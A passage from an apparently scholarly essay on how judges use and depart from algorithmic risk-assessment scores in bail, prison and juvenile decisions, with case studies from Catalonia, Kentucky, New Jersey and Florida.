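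The directive applies to courts, but data protection regulators may not supervise them when they act judicially, so a defendant would probably have to raise the argument in his own case or on appeal. Even if he won, he might gain little. If the score counted as the decision, the state could authorise it by statute with human intervention as the safeguard, and would probably say that the judge already provides this. The defendant would then have to show that the judge had not really reconsidered the score.

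It would be hard to prove that a judge draws strongly on scores. A high rate of agreement is weak evidence, because the judge and the tool rely on much of the same record. Suppose a judge would agree with the tool in 85 cases out of 100 without seeing the scores, and in 90 after seeing them. The scores raised agreement by only five cases, although agreeing in 90 looks like near-total deference.

Comparing people on either side of a cut-off gives better evidence. If people just above it have almost the same records and risk as people just below it, but judges detain them far more often, the risk category is probably influencing the judges. Researchers could also study what happened when officials moved a cut-off or changed the weights. A court could ask judges to record a provisional decision before they see the score, which would show how often they change their minds after seeing it.

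Most of this evidence concerns judges as a group. The German court in *SCHUFA* also relied on a group pattern, what lenders usually did, and one applicant could benefit from it. But a criminal appeal concerns one judge and one defendant, and a pattern across a courthouse does not establish that this judge deferred to the tool in this case. If criminal courts ever apply the *SCHUFA* test, it will probably work better for challenging a system for using scores than for challenging one defendant's sentence.

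### National and international rules

France has had one of the strictest rules on paper since 1978. What is now Article 47 of its data protection law bars courts from basing a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. For most other decisions, the article forbids automated processing only as the sole basis. The difference suggests that a French judge may not base a decision even partly on such a score. But a supporter of a tool like the PSA could argue that age and missed court dates are not aspects of personality.

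France has also made it harder to detect when judges defer to a tool. A 2019 law makes it a crime to reuse judges' identity data to analyse, compare or predict their professional practices, so a researcher could risk prosecution for showing that a named judge nearly always followed a tool.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 reserves for the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, on assessing facts and evidence, and on what order to make. It does not specify how much weight a judge may give a tool's score, and one who adopts the tool's estimate as her own view has arguably still made the decision herself.

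The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, comes closer to naming a ground for departure. Under its non-binding 2018 charter on AI in judicial systems, professionals should not necessarily be bound by a tool's result, in light of the specific features of the case. Every case has specific features, so a judge would still have to work out which ones matter. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals, also non-binding, include human oversight among fifteen principles.

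The right to an independent tribunal under the European Convention on Human Rights might provide a more definite ground for disregarding a tool. *IA que sugiere soluciones* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) argues that independence requires information the judge can understand and check, as well as freedom from outside pressure. If courts accepted this, a judge would have reason to disregard any score whose method was secret, whatever the facts of the case. That would be a fairly clear rule, and it would exclude COMPAS.

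### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia's prison service has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009, and several people can handle a score before a judge sees it. In the full version, staff rate a prisoner on 43 risk factors, such as criminal history, conduct in prison and family support. The tool then rates the risk of outcomes including violent reoffending and failure to return from leave as low, medium or high. Staff normally repeat the assessment every six months.

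These ratings matter because, under Spanish prison law, a prisoner's degree of freedom depends more on individual progress in treatment than on time served, and risk has gained weight in judging that progress (Alemán Aróstegui, 2023, *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*). Prison professionals see the rating first. A treatment board then considers leave, a move to an open regime or parole. A specialised judge decides on parole, approves longer periods of leave for many prisoners and hears appeals, usually with the prison's reports in front of her.

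Staff may change the rating, but according to 2021 press reports citing the Catalan authorities, they disagreed with it in only 3.2 per cent of cases. A board that accepts nearly every rating gives the judge little information beyond the rating itself, though she may take its endorsement of a "high" rating as a second opinion. The true rate of disagreement may be higher. Staff also fill in the questionnaire, and someone who expects a rating they think is wrong could answer a borderline item differently, leaving no recorded change.

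A similar figure comes from VioGén, a system that Spanish police use to assess the danger to victims of gender violence. An Eticas Foundation audit, cited by Sanz Gallardo, found that officers kept the automatic rating in 95 per cent of assessments. Sanz Gallardo attributes this partly to anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to influence later judgement, and concludes that human supervision has become a formality. That may be right, but the 95 per cent figure does not prove it, for the same reason that a judge's rate of agreement with a tool does not.

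Fear of blame may also explain why officials follow a tool. According to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), an official who contradicts a tool has to write a detailed justification and carries the responsibility alone. If a prisoner she favoured for leave commits a crime, her superiors and the press will ask why she ignored an official warning. If she follows the tool and it is wrong, the mistake looks like a fault in the protocol.

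This account fits lenient departures much better than stricter ones. An official who refuses to release a low-risk prisoner will seldom face a scandal, because nobody can see that the prisoner would not have reoffended. Fear of blame should therefore make officials reluctant to go below the score and fairly willing to go above it, and a right to disregard the tool does not correct that imbalance.

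Caution can also do harm that the score does not measure. Alemán Aróstegui cites a 2019 Catalan study that found that prisoners released in stages reoffended less than those who served their whole sentence under the ordinary regime. Part of the difference surely reflects which prisoners the authorities chose for early release. But if staged release itself helps, refusing it because of a high rating may make reoffending more likely.

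Martínez Cristóbal concludes that the AI Act's oversight requirement is ineffective in practice. The article appeared in July 2026, more than a year before the requirement applies to any new tool, so the conclusion is better read as a prediction. The prediction is reasonable if prison staff still lack the time to examine each file and the backing to disagree.

### Whether people can do what oversight asks of them

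In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they rely on people to notice and correct an algorithm's errors, which people mostly cannot do. In his earlier experiments with Yiling Chen, lay participants could not reliably judge the accuracy of the algorithm's predictions or of their own. Green adds that oversight rules can do harm by making it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and then blame the person overseeing them when something goes wrong.

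Automation bias may be less uniform than this suggests. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with civil servants, and found no evidence that people followed algorithmic advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Martínez Cristóbal cites their article in support of automation bias, although its results count against it. The finding only partly answers Green, because people who defer no more to a machine than to an expert may still be poor at telling when either is mistaken.

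Unlike the participants in these experiments, a judge also has help from a defence lawyer, who can point out that an old conviction belongs to someone else, or that the defendant missed court because he was in hospital. The judge does not need to understand the formula to see why such a fact matters. Green's objection is much stronger against the idea that a judge can sense that a score is too high just by looking at it.

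Judges need the power to depart from a recommendation for more than catching errors. Without it, they would no longer be deciding the case, and the defendant would have nobody to persuade. This justifies giving judges the power even if they sometimes use it badly, but it does not justify relying on them to make a poor tool safe.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the decision is suitable for one and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could review its case. The AI Act imposes part of this burden. Article 27 will require public bodies to assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights before using them, and to describe their oversight measures. It does not require evidence that those measures work, so a court could comply by describing a review procedure that nobody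 had tested.

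## Making the recommendation the default: Kentucky's law of 2011

A legislature can also set the limit by prescribing an outcome for each level of risk and requiring the judge to order it unless she finds a reason not to. Kentucky did this for pretrial release in June 2011. Its judges already had risk scores, so researchers could measure the effect of the default separately from the effect of the scores.

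### What House Bill 463 required

Kentucky's incarcerated population grew considerably between 2000 and 2010. The legislature responded with House Bill 463, a law of about 150 pages that took effect on 8 June 2011. Its part on pretrial release is the Kentucky General Assembly's *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011).

The relevant section of the law provided that the court "shall order" the release of a defendant who posed a low risk of flight, was likely to appear for trial and was not likely to be a danger to others. The release was to be either on his own recognizance, which is a promise to return, or on an unsecured bond, which is a promise to pay a sum if he does not return. Either way he paid nothing to leave jail, though the judge could add other conditions. A moderate-risk defendant was to get the same kind of release, but the judge had to consider adding conditions such as satellite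 monitoring, drug tests or closer supervision. The section prescribed nothing for high-risk defendants, and a judge remained free to require them to post money bail before they could leave jail.

Although the section used the word "shall", it did not mention a risk-assessment tool. It made release depend on the risk that the defendant posed, which the judge had to decide. If a court officer reported a low score but the judge thought the defendant would flee, the default of mandatory release did not apply, and she could set money bail without violating the statute.

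The section did not require the judge to record why she had set money bail. It required a written order with reasons only if she refused a defendant the credit towards bail that he earned in jail. The credit was $100 a day, so a man held on $1,000 would get out after ten days. A judge could refuse it to someone she found to be a flight risk or a danger.

The Kentucky General Assembly's *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense* sets a tighter rule for drug charges that usually lead to probation. Release without money bail is again the default, but a judge who departs from it must find a flight risk or danger and document her reasons. New Jersey later imposed a more general duty to explain departures.

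### How a judge left the default

Judges in Kentucky make most bail decisions by telephone. In the procedure that the economist Alex Albright describes in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025), a pretrial officer employed by the courts interviewed the defendant in jail and calculated his risk score. Within 24 hours the officer rang a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the line, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge. After June 2011 a judge who wanted to depart from the default had to give a reason, but a few words to the officer, such as "flight risk", were enough.

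The tool at the time was the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a list of twelve yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points. Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer told the judge the level but not the points.

The man from the earlier example, arrested for theft, would have scored 7 points for having another charge pending, 2 for his one misdemeanour conviction and 2 for his one missed court date. His total of 11 would have made him a moderate risk, so the default was release. But the tool also added 2 points for anyone without a verified local address going back at least a year, and 1 for anyone without verified means of support. If he had neither, his total would have been 14, and the default would no longer have covered him.

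### The first rise and the slide back

In 2018, Megan Stevenson, a law professor, published the first study of the reform. She used an interrupted time series, which compares outcomes after a certain date with the trend before it. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after risk assessment became mandatory. The rise was larger among people whom the tool rated low or moderate risk.

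By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the gain had disappeared, leaving less than 6.5 points. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways". Ashley Spalding, research director at the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy, also noticed judges overriding the tool's findings.

These figures cover the terms of release. The number of people who left jail probably rose by less, since some of those spared money bail could have paid it. Kentucky also replaced its tool with the PSA in July 2013, in the middle of the decline, so judges in 2016 saw different scores from those used in 2011. That change may explain part of the decline. Habit is still a plausible explanation, because a judge needs only two words to depart from the default. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) concluded that the effects of risk tools "depend crucially on how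 judges use them".

### Separating the recommendation from the prediction

A before-and-after comparison captures the effects of everything that changed in June 2011, and House Bill 463 made many changes. For example, it required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so a different mix of people reached the bail judge. Albright wanted to isolate the effect of the recommendation to release. Judges could already hear a defendant's risk level before June 2011, but without a recommendation.

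She used court records from 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, during which the formula stayed the same, and left out the offences that the citation rule affected, leaving about 131,000 cases. The records contained the risk levels but not the points, so she recalculated the points from the recorded facts.

Albright's first method, differences-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Low- and moderate-risk defendants gained a recommendation in June 2011, while high-risk defendants did not. If release without money bail had risen by 17 points in the first group and 2 points in the second, she would attribute 2 points to whatever affected both groups and the other 15 to the recommendation. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the recommendation. She found no sign that their trends were diverging beforehand, but she had less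 than three months of earlier data to check.

The actual estimate was also about 15 percentage points, an increase of roughly half over the 31 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges had released without money bail before the law. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. Release without money bail rose by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60 per cent among people who scored 0, and by 10.1 percentage points from a base of 18 per cent among people who scored 13.

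Her second method, differences-in-discontinuities, compares only people close to the cut-off. After June 2011, a defendant with 13 points had a recommendation for release and one with 14 did not. A gap in their treatment could also come from the officer's label, which was "moderate" for the first and "high" for the second, or from criminal history, since people just above the cut-off were more likely to have an earlier felony conviction. Both differences already existed before June 2011, so Albright measured the gap in treatment in each period and subtracted the earlier gap from the later one. She then did the same at the lower cut-off, between 5 and 6 points, where only the label changes.

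| Gap in release without money bail | Before June 2011 | After June 2011 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

The 6.2 percentage points in the first row are her estimate of the recommendation's effect near the cut-off. Only 16 per cent of people who scored 14 were released without money bail, so the effect is about 40 per cent of that rate.

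The 6.2 points could include some of the effect of the prediction as well as that of the recommendation. The reform also made risk levels a compulsory part of the telephone call, where they had been optional, so a judge who had never asked for the level before June 2011 began receiving the prediction and the recommendation at the same time.

If the label "low" matters equally to judges whenever they hear it, the ratio of 7.9 to 9.9 in the table's second row suggests that they had heard it in about 80 per cent of cases before the reform. Albright applied this share to the higher cut-off, where she calculated that the label could be worth at most 8.1 points. Hearing it for the first time in the other 20 per cent of cases could therefore explain at most 1.6 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30 to 40 per cent.

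This range is too narrow because it is calculated as if the 80 per cent were exact. That figure comes from two estimates whose difference is not statistically significant, and one of them uses less than three months of cases.

A simpler check is more persuasive. Albright looked at people charged only with misdemeanours who had no risk points, about 7 per cent of cases. A judge could see at once that such a person was low risk, so the label would have added almost no information. Release without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points in this group, from a base of 66 per cent.

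Other research that Albright cites also suggests that recommendations influence decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied cases where someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended under sentencing guidelines, and found that the errors affected the actual sentences. Hausman found that release rates at the American immigration enforcement agency fell by half after it removed release recommendations from its risk-assessment tool, though the tool's predictions changed at the same time.

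### Protection from blame

Why would a judge who already knew that a defendant was low risk release him more readily because of a recommendation? Albright suggests that it protects her from blame. In her model, as in the Catalan prisons, a mistaken release comes to light and a needless detention usually does not. The judge sets money bail when

*P*(detention) × *cost of detention* < *P*(misconduct) × *cost of misconduct*

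where the first probability is the chance that he cannot pay and stays in jail, the second is the chance of misconduct if she releases him without money bail, and both costs are costs to the judge's reputation.

Suppose a defendant has a 20 per cent chance of misconduct if released, and the judge rates the blame she would receive for it at 10. The expected blame for release is then 2. Suppose also that money bail has a 50 per cent chance of keeping him in jail, and that she rates the criticism for jailing him at 3. The expected criticism for money bail is 1.5, which is lower, so she sets it. Now suppose the legislature recommends release, so she can point to the law if something goes wrong. If this lowers the blame from 10 to 7, the expected blame for release falls to 1.4 and she releases him, although her view of him has not changed.

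Albright could test the model's prediction. If recommendations only conveyed information, judges who already knew the risk levels should not have changed their decisions. But release rose for low- and moderate-risk defendants and stayed the same for high-risk ones, as the model predicts if recommendations reduce blame.

But the result does not establish that blame was the reason. Kentucky's recommendation was in a statute that used the word "shall", and judges may have released more people because they thought the law required it. Having to state a reason, however briefly, may also have deterred some judges from setting money bail out of habit. Both explanations predict the same pattern as blame does. A better test would be whether the default had more effect where judges faced contested elections, because obedience to the law should not depend on elections.

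The direct evidence about blame is anecdotal. Albright cites a report of New York City judges saying in court that they released people only "because the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and people called for the district attorney's removal, partly because the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. Under Kentucky's default, the fear of blame favoured low-risk defendants, because a judge who released one could now cite the legislature in her defence.

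### Unequal departures for Black and white defendants

In the 2024 version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright ran the first comparison separately for white and Black defendants. She found that Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same score, even though both received the same recommendation. The law therefore widened the gap between them.

Most of this came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation. Stevenson had also found that uneven responses across the state could widen racial gaps.

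This can happen even if every judge treats the Black and white defendants before her alike. Suppose one judge follows the new default and releases 20 more of every 100 defendants without money bail, while a second changes nothing. If 80 per cent of white defendants and 50 per cent of Black defendants come before the first judge, the rate of release without money bail rises by 16 points for white defendants and 10 for Black defendants. An appeal court that reviewed either judge's cases would find no discrimination.

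Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political cover. This is a guess about motives, and local differences in jail space or court culture could also explain the pattern. The 2025 version omits the racial analysis, which therefore deserves less weight than the main estimates.

### How much a default with an easy exit changed

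About 90 per cent of cases were rated low or moderate risk, yet judges had been releasing only about a third of all defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off at 4 points would have matched their existing practice. The legislature set it at 14, and so asked judges to decide differently in most of their cases.

The default changed judges' decisions in about one case in six. The share of covered defendants whom judges released rose by 15 to 20 points, from 31 per cent to around half, and judges set money bail or ordered detention for the rest. That is a poor result for a rule containing the word "shall", but a good one for a rule that a judge could depart from by saying two words on the telephone. The default also had more effect than the Wisconsin warnings did in Engel and Grgić-Hlača's experiment.

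Some of the departures must have been justified. A judge may have known that a defendant had relatives abroad and had just sold his car, and the exception allowed her to act on that. But the stated reason "flight risk" only repeats the statutory test, so we can't tell from the record how many departures rested on private information. Under the rule, a judge who had slipped back into old habits also had no occasion to notice it.

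### Kentucky's law today

By 2014 the legislature had added a duty to consider the risk assessment, as the Kentucky General Assembly's *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant* shows. The default survives in the version that FindLaw lists as current in January 2025, which keeps "shall" for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but only if pretrial officers can interview, assess and identify them. The judge must consider the assessment together with other statutory factors, which gives her a firmer basis for disagreeing with it. A separate section, also on FindLaw, requires the state's Supreme Court to write recommended guidelines for releasing moderate- and high-risk defendants who would otherwise wait for trial in jail.

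A release programme from 2017 relies more directly on the score. According to the law firm Adams Attorneys, it covers people charged with non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours or lesser violations who score between 2 and 7 on a scale that runs to 12. The scale is apparently the sum of the PSA's two six-point scores, although the tool's sponsors now forbid courts to combine them. On that basis, the man in the example, with two scores of 4, would total 8, one point too high to qualify.

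The Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to pretrial release* (2026), a bill, would base the default on the tool's own risk category, so that a judge could no longer avoid it by assessing the risk differently. For many lesser charges, a pretrial officer would release low- and moderate-risk defendants without asking a judge. For a low-risk defendant on a more serious charge that is not violent, sexual or on a list for closer scrutiny, the judge would have to order release on standard conditions, without exception. She would also have to hold a moderate-risk defendant charged with a violent or sexual offence until a hearing within five days. To detain him after that, she would need clear and convincing evidence that no conditions would be enough, and would have to give her reasons in writing.

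The Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to pretrial release* (2025) went to the House Judiciary Committee in February 2025. A later bill with the same aims, the Assembly's *House Bill 327* (2026), went to the same committee on 20 January 2026, and no action has been recorded since.

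## Written reasons for departing, and review on appeal

A Kentucky judge could depart from the default by saying two words on the telephone, whereas New Jersey requires written reasons. Under *Section 2A:162-23* of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2019), a judge whose order contradicts a recommendation in a risk assessment must explain why in the document that releases the defendant. The statute does not list acceptable or unacceptable reasons, so on its own it requires only that the judge give some explanation. It starts to limit the decision itself once an appeal court can find the explanation inadequate and send the case back.

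The duty covers both stricter and more lenient release orders. For the invented defendant, a judge would have to explain either home detention or release on a bare promise to return. If she detained him, this section would not apply, because there would be no release document. But she would need clear and convincing evidence that no conditions were enough, and ordinary court rules would require her to make findings.

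### An unexplained departure

The first important test came in *State of New Jersey v. C.W.*, less than three months after the statute took effect in January 2017. C.W., who was 20, was charged with attempting to sexually assault an eleven-year-old neighbour. The PSA scored his risk of missing court at 1 out of 6 and his risk of a new arrest at 2, with no violence flag, but the recommendation was against release. The one-page report did not show how such low scores had led to that recommendation. The defence argued that the charge had triggered it automatically, and the appeal court did not have enough information to tell whether it had.

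The trial judge released C.W. to home detention with electronic monitoring, citing his ties to the area, his job prospects and his clean adult record. His juvenile record, which the tool does not count, was much worse. A court had found that he attempted a sexual assault as a boy, and it ordered three years of confinement after he twice violated probation. Officials had placed him in the highest of three risk tiers for sex offenders, although another court had ordered a partial reconsideration of that rating.

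The prosecutor asked to appeal, and the New Jersey Appellate Division ordered the judge to supply the missing written reasons. The judge did so two days later, again citing the low scores and not mentioning the recommendation.

The appeal court held that a judge must consider the recommendation but need not follow it, and that she must explain a departure even if a computer generated the advice automatically from the charge. It thought the judge could learn little about C.W. from the scores, because they left out his juvenile record and he had had little chance to miss a court date during several years in confinement. The court told the trial judge to reconsider with a fuller record and, instead of ordering his detention, left the strict release conditions in place meanwhile.

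The trial judge had accepted the low risk prediction and rejected the harsh advice attached to it, but the appeal court worried mainly that the prediction was too low. The juvenile record made caution sensible, but if the defence was right about the automatic trigger, the advice was cautious for an unrelated reason.

The judge may not have realised that the order was a departure. The report read "Release Not Recommended" and then listed conditions to impose if the judge released him anyway, so the two could look like equal options. The state's court administrators dropped that format in March 2017.

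### How closely an appeal court looks

The Appellate Division also decided in C.W.'s case how much deference trial judges should get. An appeal court reviews the decision to release or detain for abuse of discretion, which leaves the judge a good deal of freedom. It reviews legal questions *de novo*, meaning it decides them afresh. It treats a failure to give adequate reasons as a legal question, so a judge has very little freedom to leave her decision unexplained.

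The court justified this deference by saying that trial judges would hear these cases constantly and become good at them, and that frequent appeals would delay trials. It admitted that many detention hearings involve no witnesses, so appeal judges often have the same papers as the trial judge. That weakens the case for deference, and most federal appeal courts, which apply a similar bail statute, review detention decisions independently.

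The Supreme Court of New Jersey adopted the deferential approach in *State v. S.N.* (2018) and restated the test later that year in *State v. Jonathan Mercedes*. Under this test, an appeal court may overturn a detention ruling if the judge relied on an impermissible ground or on irrelevant or inappropriate factors, failed to consider all the relevant factors, or made a clear error in judgement.

An appeal court can send a case back solely because the judge did not explain the decision. In *State v. Baker* (2017), a judge departed from a recommendation to detain without writing down why. The Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back only for the judge to supply the reasons. This is a weak remedy, because the judge, like the trial judge in *Loomis*, gives the reasons after learning of the challenge.

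Review goes deeper when the judge has given reasons. Jonathan Mercedes faced charges over a road-rage shooting and, separately, over 349 bags of heroin that police found in a car he was driving. His scores were 4 and 4 in the shooting case, with a violence flag, and 5 and 6 in the drug case. Both assessments came with advice against release. The judge released him on level 3 monitoring and explained why, and the Supreme Court went through the explanation point by point:

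- The drug assessment counted the shooting as a pending charge. The judge doubted this, because nobody had yet arrested Mercedes for the shooting when police found the drugs. The justices agreed that it was a mistake, possibly the result of a wrong arrest date on a form.
- The judge treated two drug convictions as one because the sentences came on the same day. The PSA's formula also gives no extra points for a second non-violent conviction, but the justices said that a judge weighing the whole case should normally count both.
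- Mercedes had missed court nine times, eight of them between 2010 and 2014. The justices thought the judge had given this too little weight.
- The judge questioned the reliability of an informant. The justices said that this was a matter for a later hearing on whether the search was lawful.

The Supreme Court could not tell how far the mistakes had affected the result, so it sent the case back. It could separate the good reason from the bad ones only because the judge had explained the decision. The good reason, that the judge had found an error in the tool's input, is also a clear example of what justifies a departure.

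In *State of New Jersey v. Ceatta A. Thomas* (2023), the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division, again overturned a departure the judge had explained. Thomas, who was 51 and had no criminal record, had allegedly pointed a gun at several people and beaten on a transgender neighbour's door with it. Her risk scores were 2 and 1, but the gun charges led to a recommendation against release. The judge sent her to home detention at her mother's house without electronic monitoring, citing her low scores and the lack of a violence flag or earlier pending charges. The judge also ordered a mental health evaluation within 21 days of release. The appeal court thought the evaluation should have come before release, because nobody could design safe conditions without knowing her mental condition.

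The decision is not binding in other cases, but as in *C.W.*, the trial judge gave low scores as the reason for rejecting the tool's recommendation, and the appeal court objected that the scores missed something important about the defendant. Appellate review in New Jersey has therefore partly served to check excessive trust in the tool, even though both trial judges had departed from its recommendation.

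### Advice that rests only on the charge

The Supreme Court decided Hassan Travis's appeal together with Mercedes's. Travis had allegedly robbed a man and shot at him. He had no convictions and the lowest possible scores, 1 and 1, but a charge of first-degree robbery led to a recommendation against release regardless of the scores. New Jersey's statute presumes release for that charge.

Court Rule 3:4A(b)(5) allowed the judge to treat the advice as *prima facie* evidence, which can establish a point unless something else outweighs it. In theory, a judge could have detained Travis by relying only on advice that was itself based only on the charge. The judge in his case also cited the violence of the offence, the fingerprints, the victim's identification of him, and his motive to flee.

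Travis pleaded guilty before the Supreme Court ruled, so the justices did not decide whether his detention was right, but they changed the rule. Advice against release that rests only on the type of offence can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, because the legislature presumes detention for these once the judge finds probable cause. In other cases, judges must still consider the advice and may rely heavily on it along with other factors.

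Prosecutors wanted to keep the old rule for cases where high scores had produced the advice. The court refused because two rules for similar-looking recommendations would confuse people, and a judge can see a high score for herself. It also let people already in jail reopen their hearings, but only if the judge had relied solely on advice of this kind. An order that gave any other reason stood. This limit has the same weakness as the American bans on using a score as the sole basis for a decision.

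In June 2022, the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning pretrial detention and amending P.L.2014, c.31* made a recommendation against release compulsory for certain gun charges. For those charges, it also restored the old rule that a judge may treat the recommendation as *prima facie* evidence for detention, provided she finds probable cause.

In *Criminal Justice Reform*, a directive from the head of the state's court administration, Grant (2022) stressed that the amendment does not create a presumption of detention. The prosecutor must still prove the need for detention by clear and convincing evidence. But the accompanying court rule provides that such a recommendation "may constitute sufficient evidence" for detention, which makes it little different in practice from a presumption. Because the legislature has ordered officials to make the same recommendation in every case on the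 list, the judge learns nothing from it that she could not learn from the charge.

### Florida's stricter rule for juvenile courts

Florida's juvenile courts apply a much more demanding standard. The state's Department of Juvenile Justice recommends what a court should do with a child who has broken the law. Its officers start with a risk-assessment tool, then consider schooling, drug use, mental health, family and similar matters, and set out their conclusions in a report. If they favour commitment, they recommend one of five levels, which *A.A.V. v. State* (2009), a Florida District Court of Appeal decision, lists from non-residential supervision upwards. A Florida judge who rejects the recommendation is therefore departing from the judgement of officials who used a tool, rather than from a table that converts scores into advice.

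The statute allows the judge to choose another level, but she must state reasons that establish, on the balance of the evidence, why she is disregarding the department's assessment and recommended level. Florida's appeal courts disagreed for years about what this meant. In 1998 a dissenting judge argued that "not just any reason will do", and that the reason must connect the features of the chosen level with the needs of the child. Several courts came to agree. In *N.B. v. State*, a 2005 case about a child who had tried to steal clothing and a pacifier, the appeal court accepted that a judge may weigh the department's facts differently, as long as she explains her choice in terms of the child's needs.

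In *K.M. v. State*, another 2005 decision, a judge had sent a girl to a high-risk facility partly because she had run away from a foster home. The appeal court said there was no evidence that a moderate-risk facility would fail to hold her, because she had never been in one. Although she had run away, that did not show why she needed a high-risk facility rather than a moderate-risk one.

The Fourth District Court of Appeal required only that evidence support the judge's stated reasons. The Florida Supreme Court heard a challenge to this approach in *C.T. v. State of Florida*. According to a rough captioned transcript, one justice pointed out that a court does not carry out investigations, and asked where a judge would ever find facts that the department lacked. The defence lawyer said that such facts might come out at the hearing, or that the judge might have grounds to read the report differently.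 The court dismissed the case in 2003 and settled the question in *E.A.R. v. State* (2009).

E.A.R. was a teenage boy with a history of abuse and foster care. He had damaged a house while trespassing, acted as lookout for an attempted car burglary, and tried to cash a stolen cheque for $400. In its report, the department described him as a risk to others and likely to reoffend, and recommended a moderate-risk facility. The judge chose a high-risk one, saying he was ungovernable, likely to run away, dangerous, a drug user and affiliated with a gang. All of these reasons came from the department's report. The Fourth District admitted that the evidence about the gang was flimsy, but upheld the decision because the other reasons had support.

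The Supreme Court of Florida overturned it by four votes to three. The majority held that before departing from the recommendation a judge must:

1. show that she understands how the two levels differ, including the kind of child each is for, the likely length of stay and the treatment available; and
2. explain "logically and persuasively" why her level better serves the child's rehabilitation, in the least restrictive setting, while still protecting the public.

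Repeating the department's facts is not enough. The judge must identify something significant that the department overlooked, misconstrued or did not consider sufficiently.

The majority's reasoning is easiest to follow as a comparison between two levels of confinement. The department knew that E.A.R. used drugs and might run away, and it concluded from those facts that he needed a moderate-risk facility. If the judge cites the same facts to conclude that he needs a high-risk one, they may justify confining him, but they do not show why moderate-risk confinement would be inadequate. The difference mattered for E.A.R. because a moderate-risk programme may allow supervised access to the community, while a high-risk one generally does not. The length of stay and the treatment can also differ.

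Justice Canady, writing for the three dissenters, objected that the legislature had given the choice to the trial judge and had asked only for reasons supported by evidence. It could have listed the permissible grounds for departure but did not. If appeal judges must decide whether an explanation is persuasive, he argued, they will end up remaking the decision from a written record, without having seen the child. He added that a single level may not be best for both rehabilitation and public safety, and that the judge may have to put one first.

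The dissent seems right that the test gives appeal courts much more power than the statute's wording suggests. Canady's last point is also a problem for the test, because a judge may accept every fact in the report and still care more about public safety than the department does. She could try to meet the test by saying that the department did not consider the danger sufficiently, but she would then be presenting a disagreement about values as a mistake by the department. The majority is more convincing about what a reason for departing has to do, because an explanation that would support the recommendation equally well does not explain the departure.

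### One case under both standards

The Florida test does not apply to adults or to bail, but we can imagine applying it to the invented defendant. Suppose a judge orders home detention with electronic monitoring for him, instead of the recommended level 2 monitoring with one call and one meeting a month. The table gives four explanations she might write and the probable result of each if he appealed.

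| Judge's explanation | New Jersey's standard | Florida's standard |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sent back for reasons | Sent back for adequate reasons or the recommended level |
| "He missed court last year and has a charge pending." | Probably upheld | Overturned, because the tool has already counted both facts |
| "He told a cousin that he will leave the state before trial." | Upheld | Probably overturned, because she has not compared the two kinds of supervision |
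| The same, and "With monthly contact he could be gone for weeks before anyone noticed, while a monitor would raise an alarm at once." | Upheld | Probably upheld |

The second explanation shows the difference between the two standards most clearly. A missed court date is relevant to bail, so a New Jersey appeal court would be unlikely to find a clear error in giving it extra weight. Under Florida's standard, the judge would have to say why this missed date should count for more than the points already added for it, for example because the defendant hid from the police for a month afterwards.

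The third row reflects Florida practice. In *T.S. v. State of Florida* (2026), Florida's Second District Court of Appeal reviewed the case of a boy whom a court had found responsible for molesting a younger child. The judge had placed him in a moderate-risk sex offender programme, which was stricter than the department had recommended. She explained that the department had not attended the trial, where evidence showed that the victim had tried to resist, and that it had given too little weight to the fact that neither the boy nor his parents saw that he needed treatment. She also worried that he could get pornography in the community.

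This looks like the overlooked information that *E.A.R.* calls for, but the appeal court reversed because the judge had not compared the levels' treatment programmes or lengths of stay, or explained why the stricter level was better for both the boy and the public. She had to add findings or follow the recommendation. The result is harsh on a judge who had evidently thought about the case, although she did not say whether the recommended level could have dealt with the same worries.

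Under Florida's remedy, the department's recommendation is also close to a default, because it applies if the judge cannot justify her own choice. In New Jersey, the advice does not automatically apply when the judge's reasons are poor.

### Reoffending inside and outside the recommended range

If Florida's department usually recommends the right level, a strict rule against departing from its recommendations should do little harm. The main evidence on whether it does comes from the disposition matrix, a table later added to the department's procedure to guide officers' recommendations. According to Wayne State University's *What is a disposition matrix?*, the table suggests a range of placements for each combination of the child's most serious current offence and assessed risk of reoffending.

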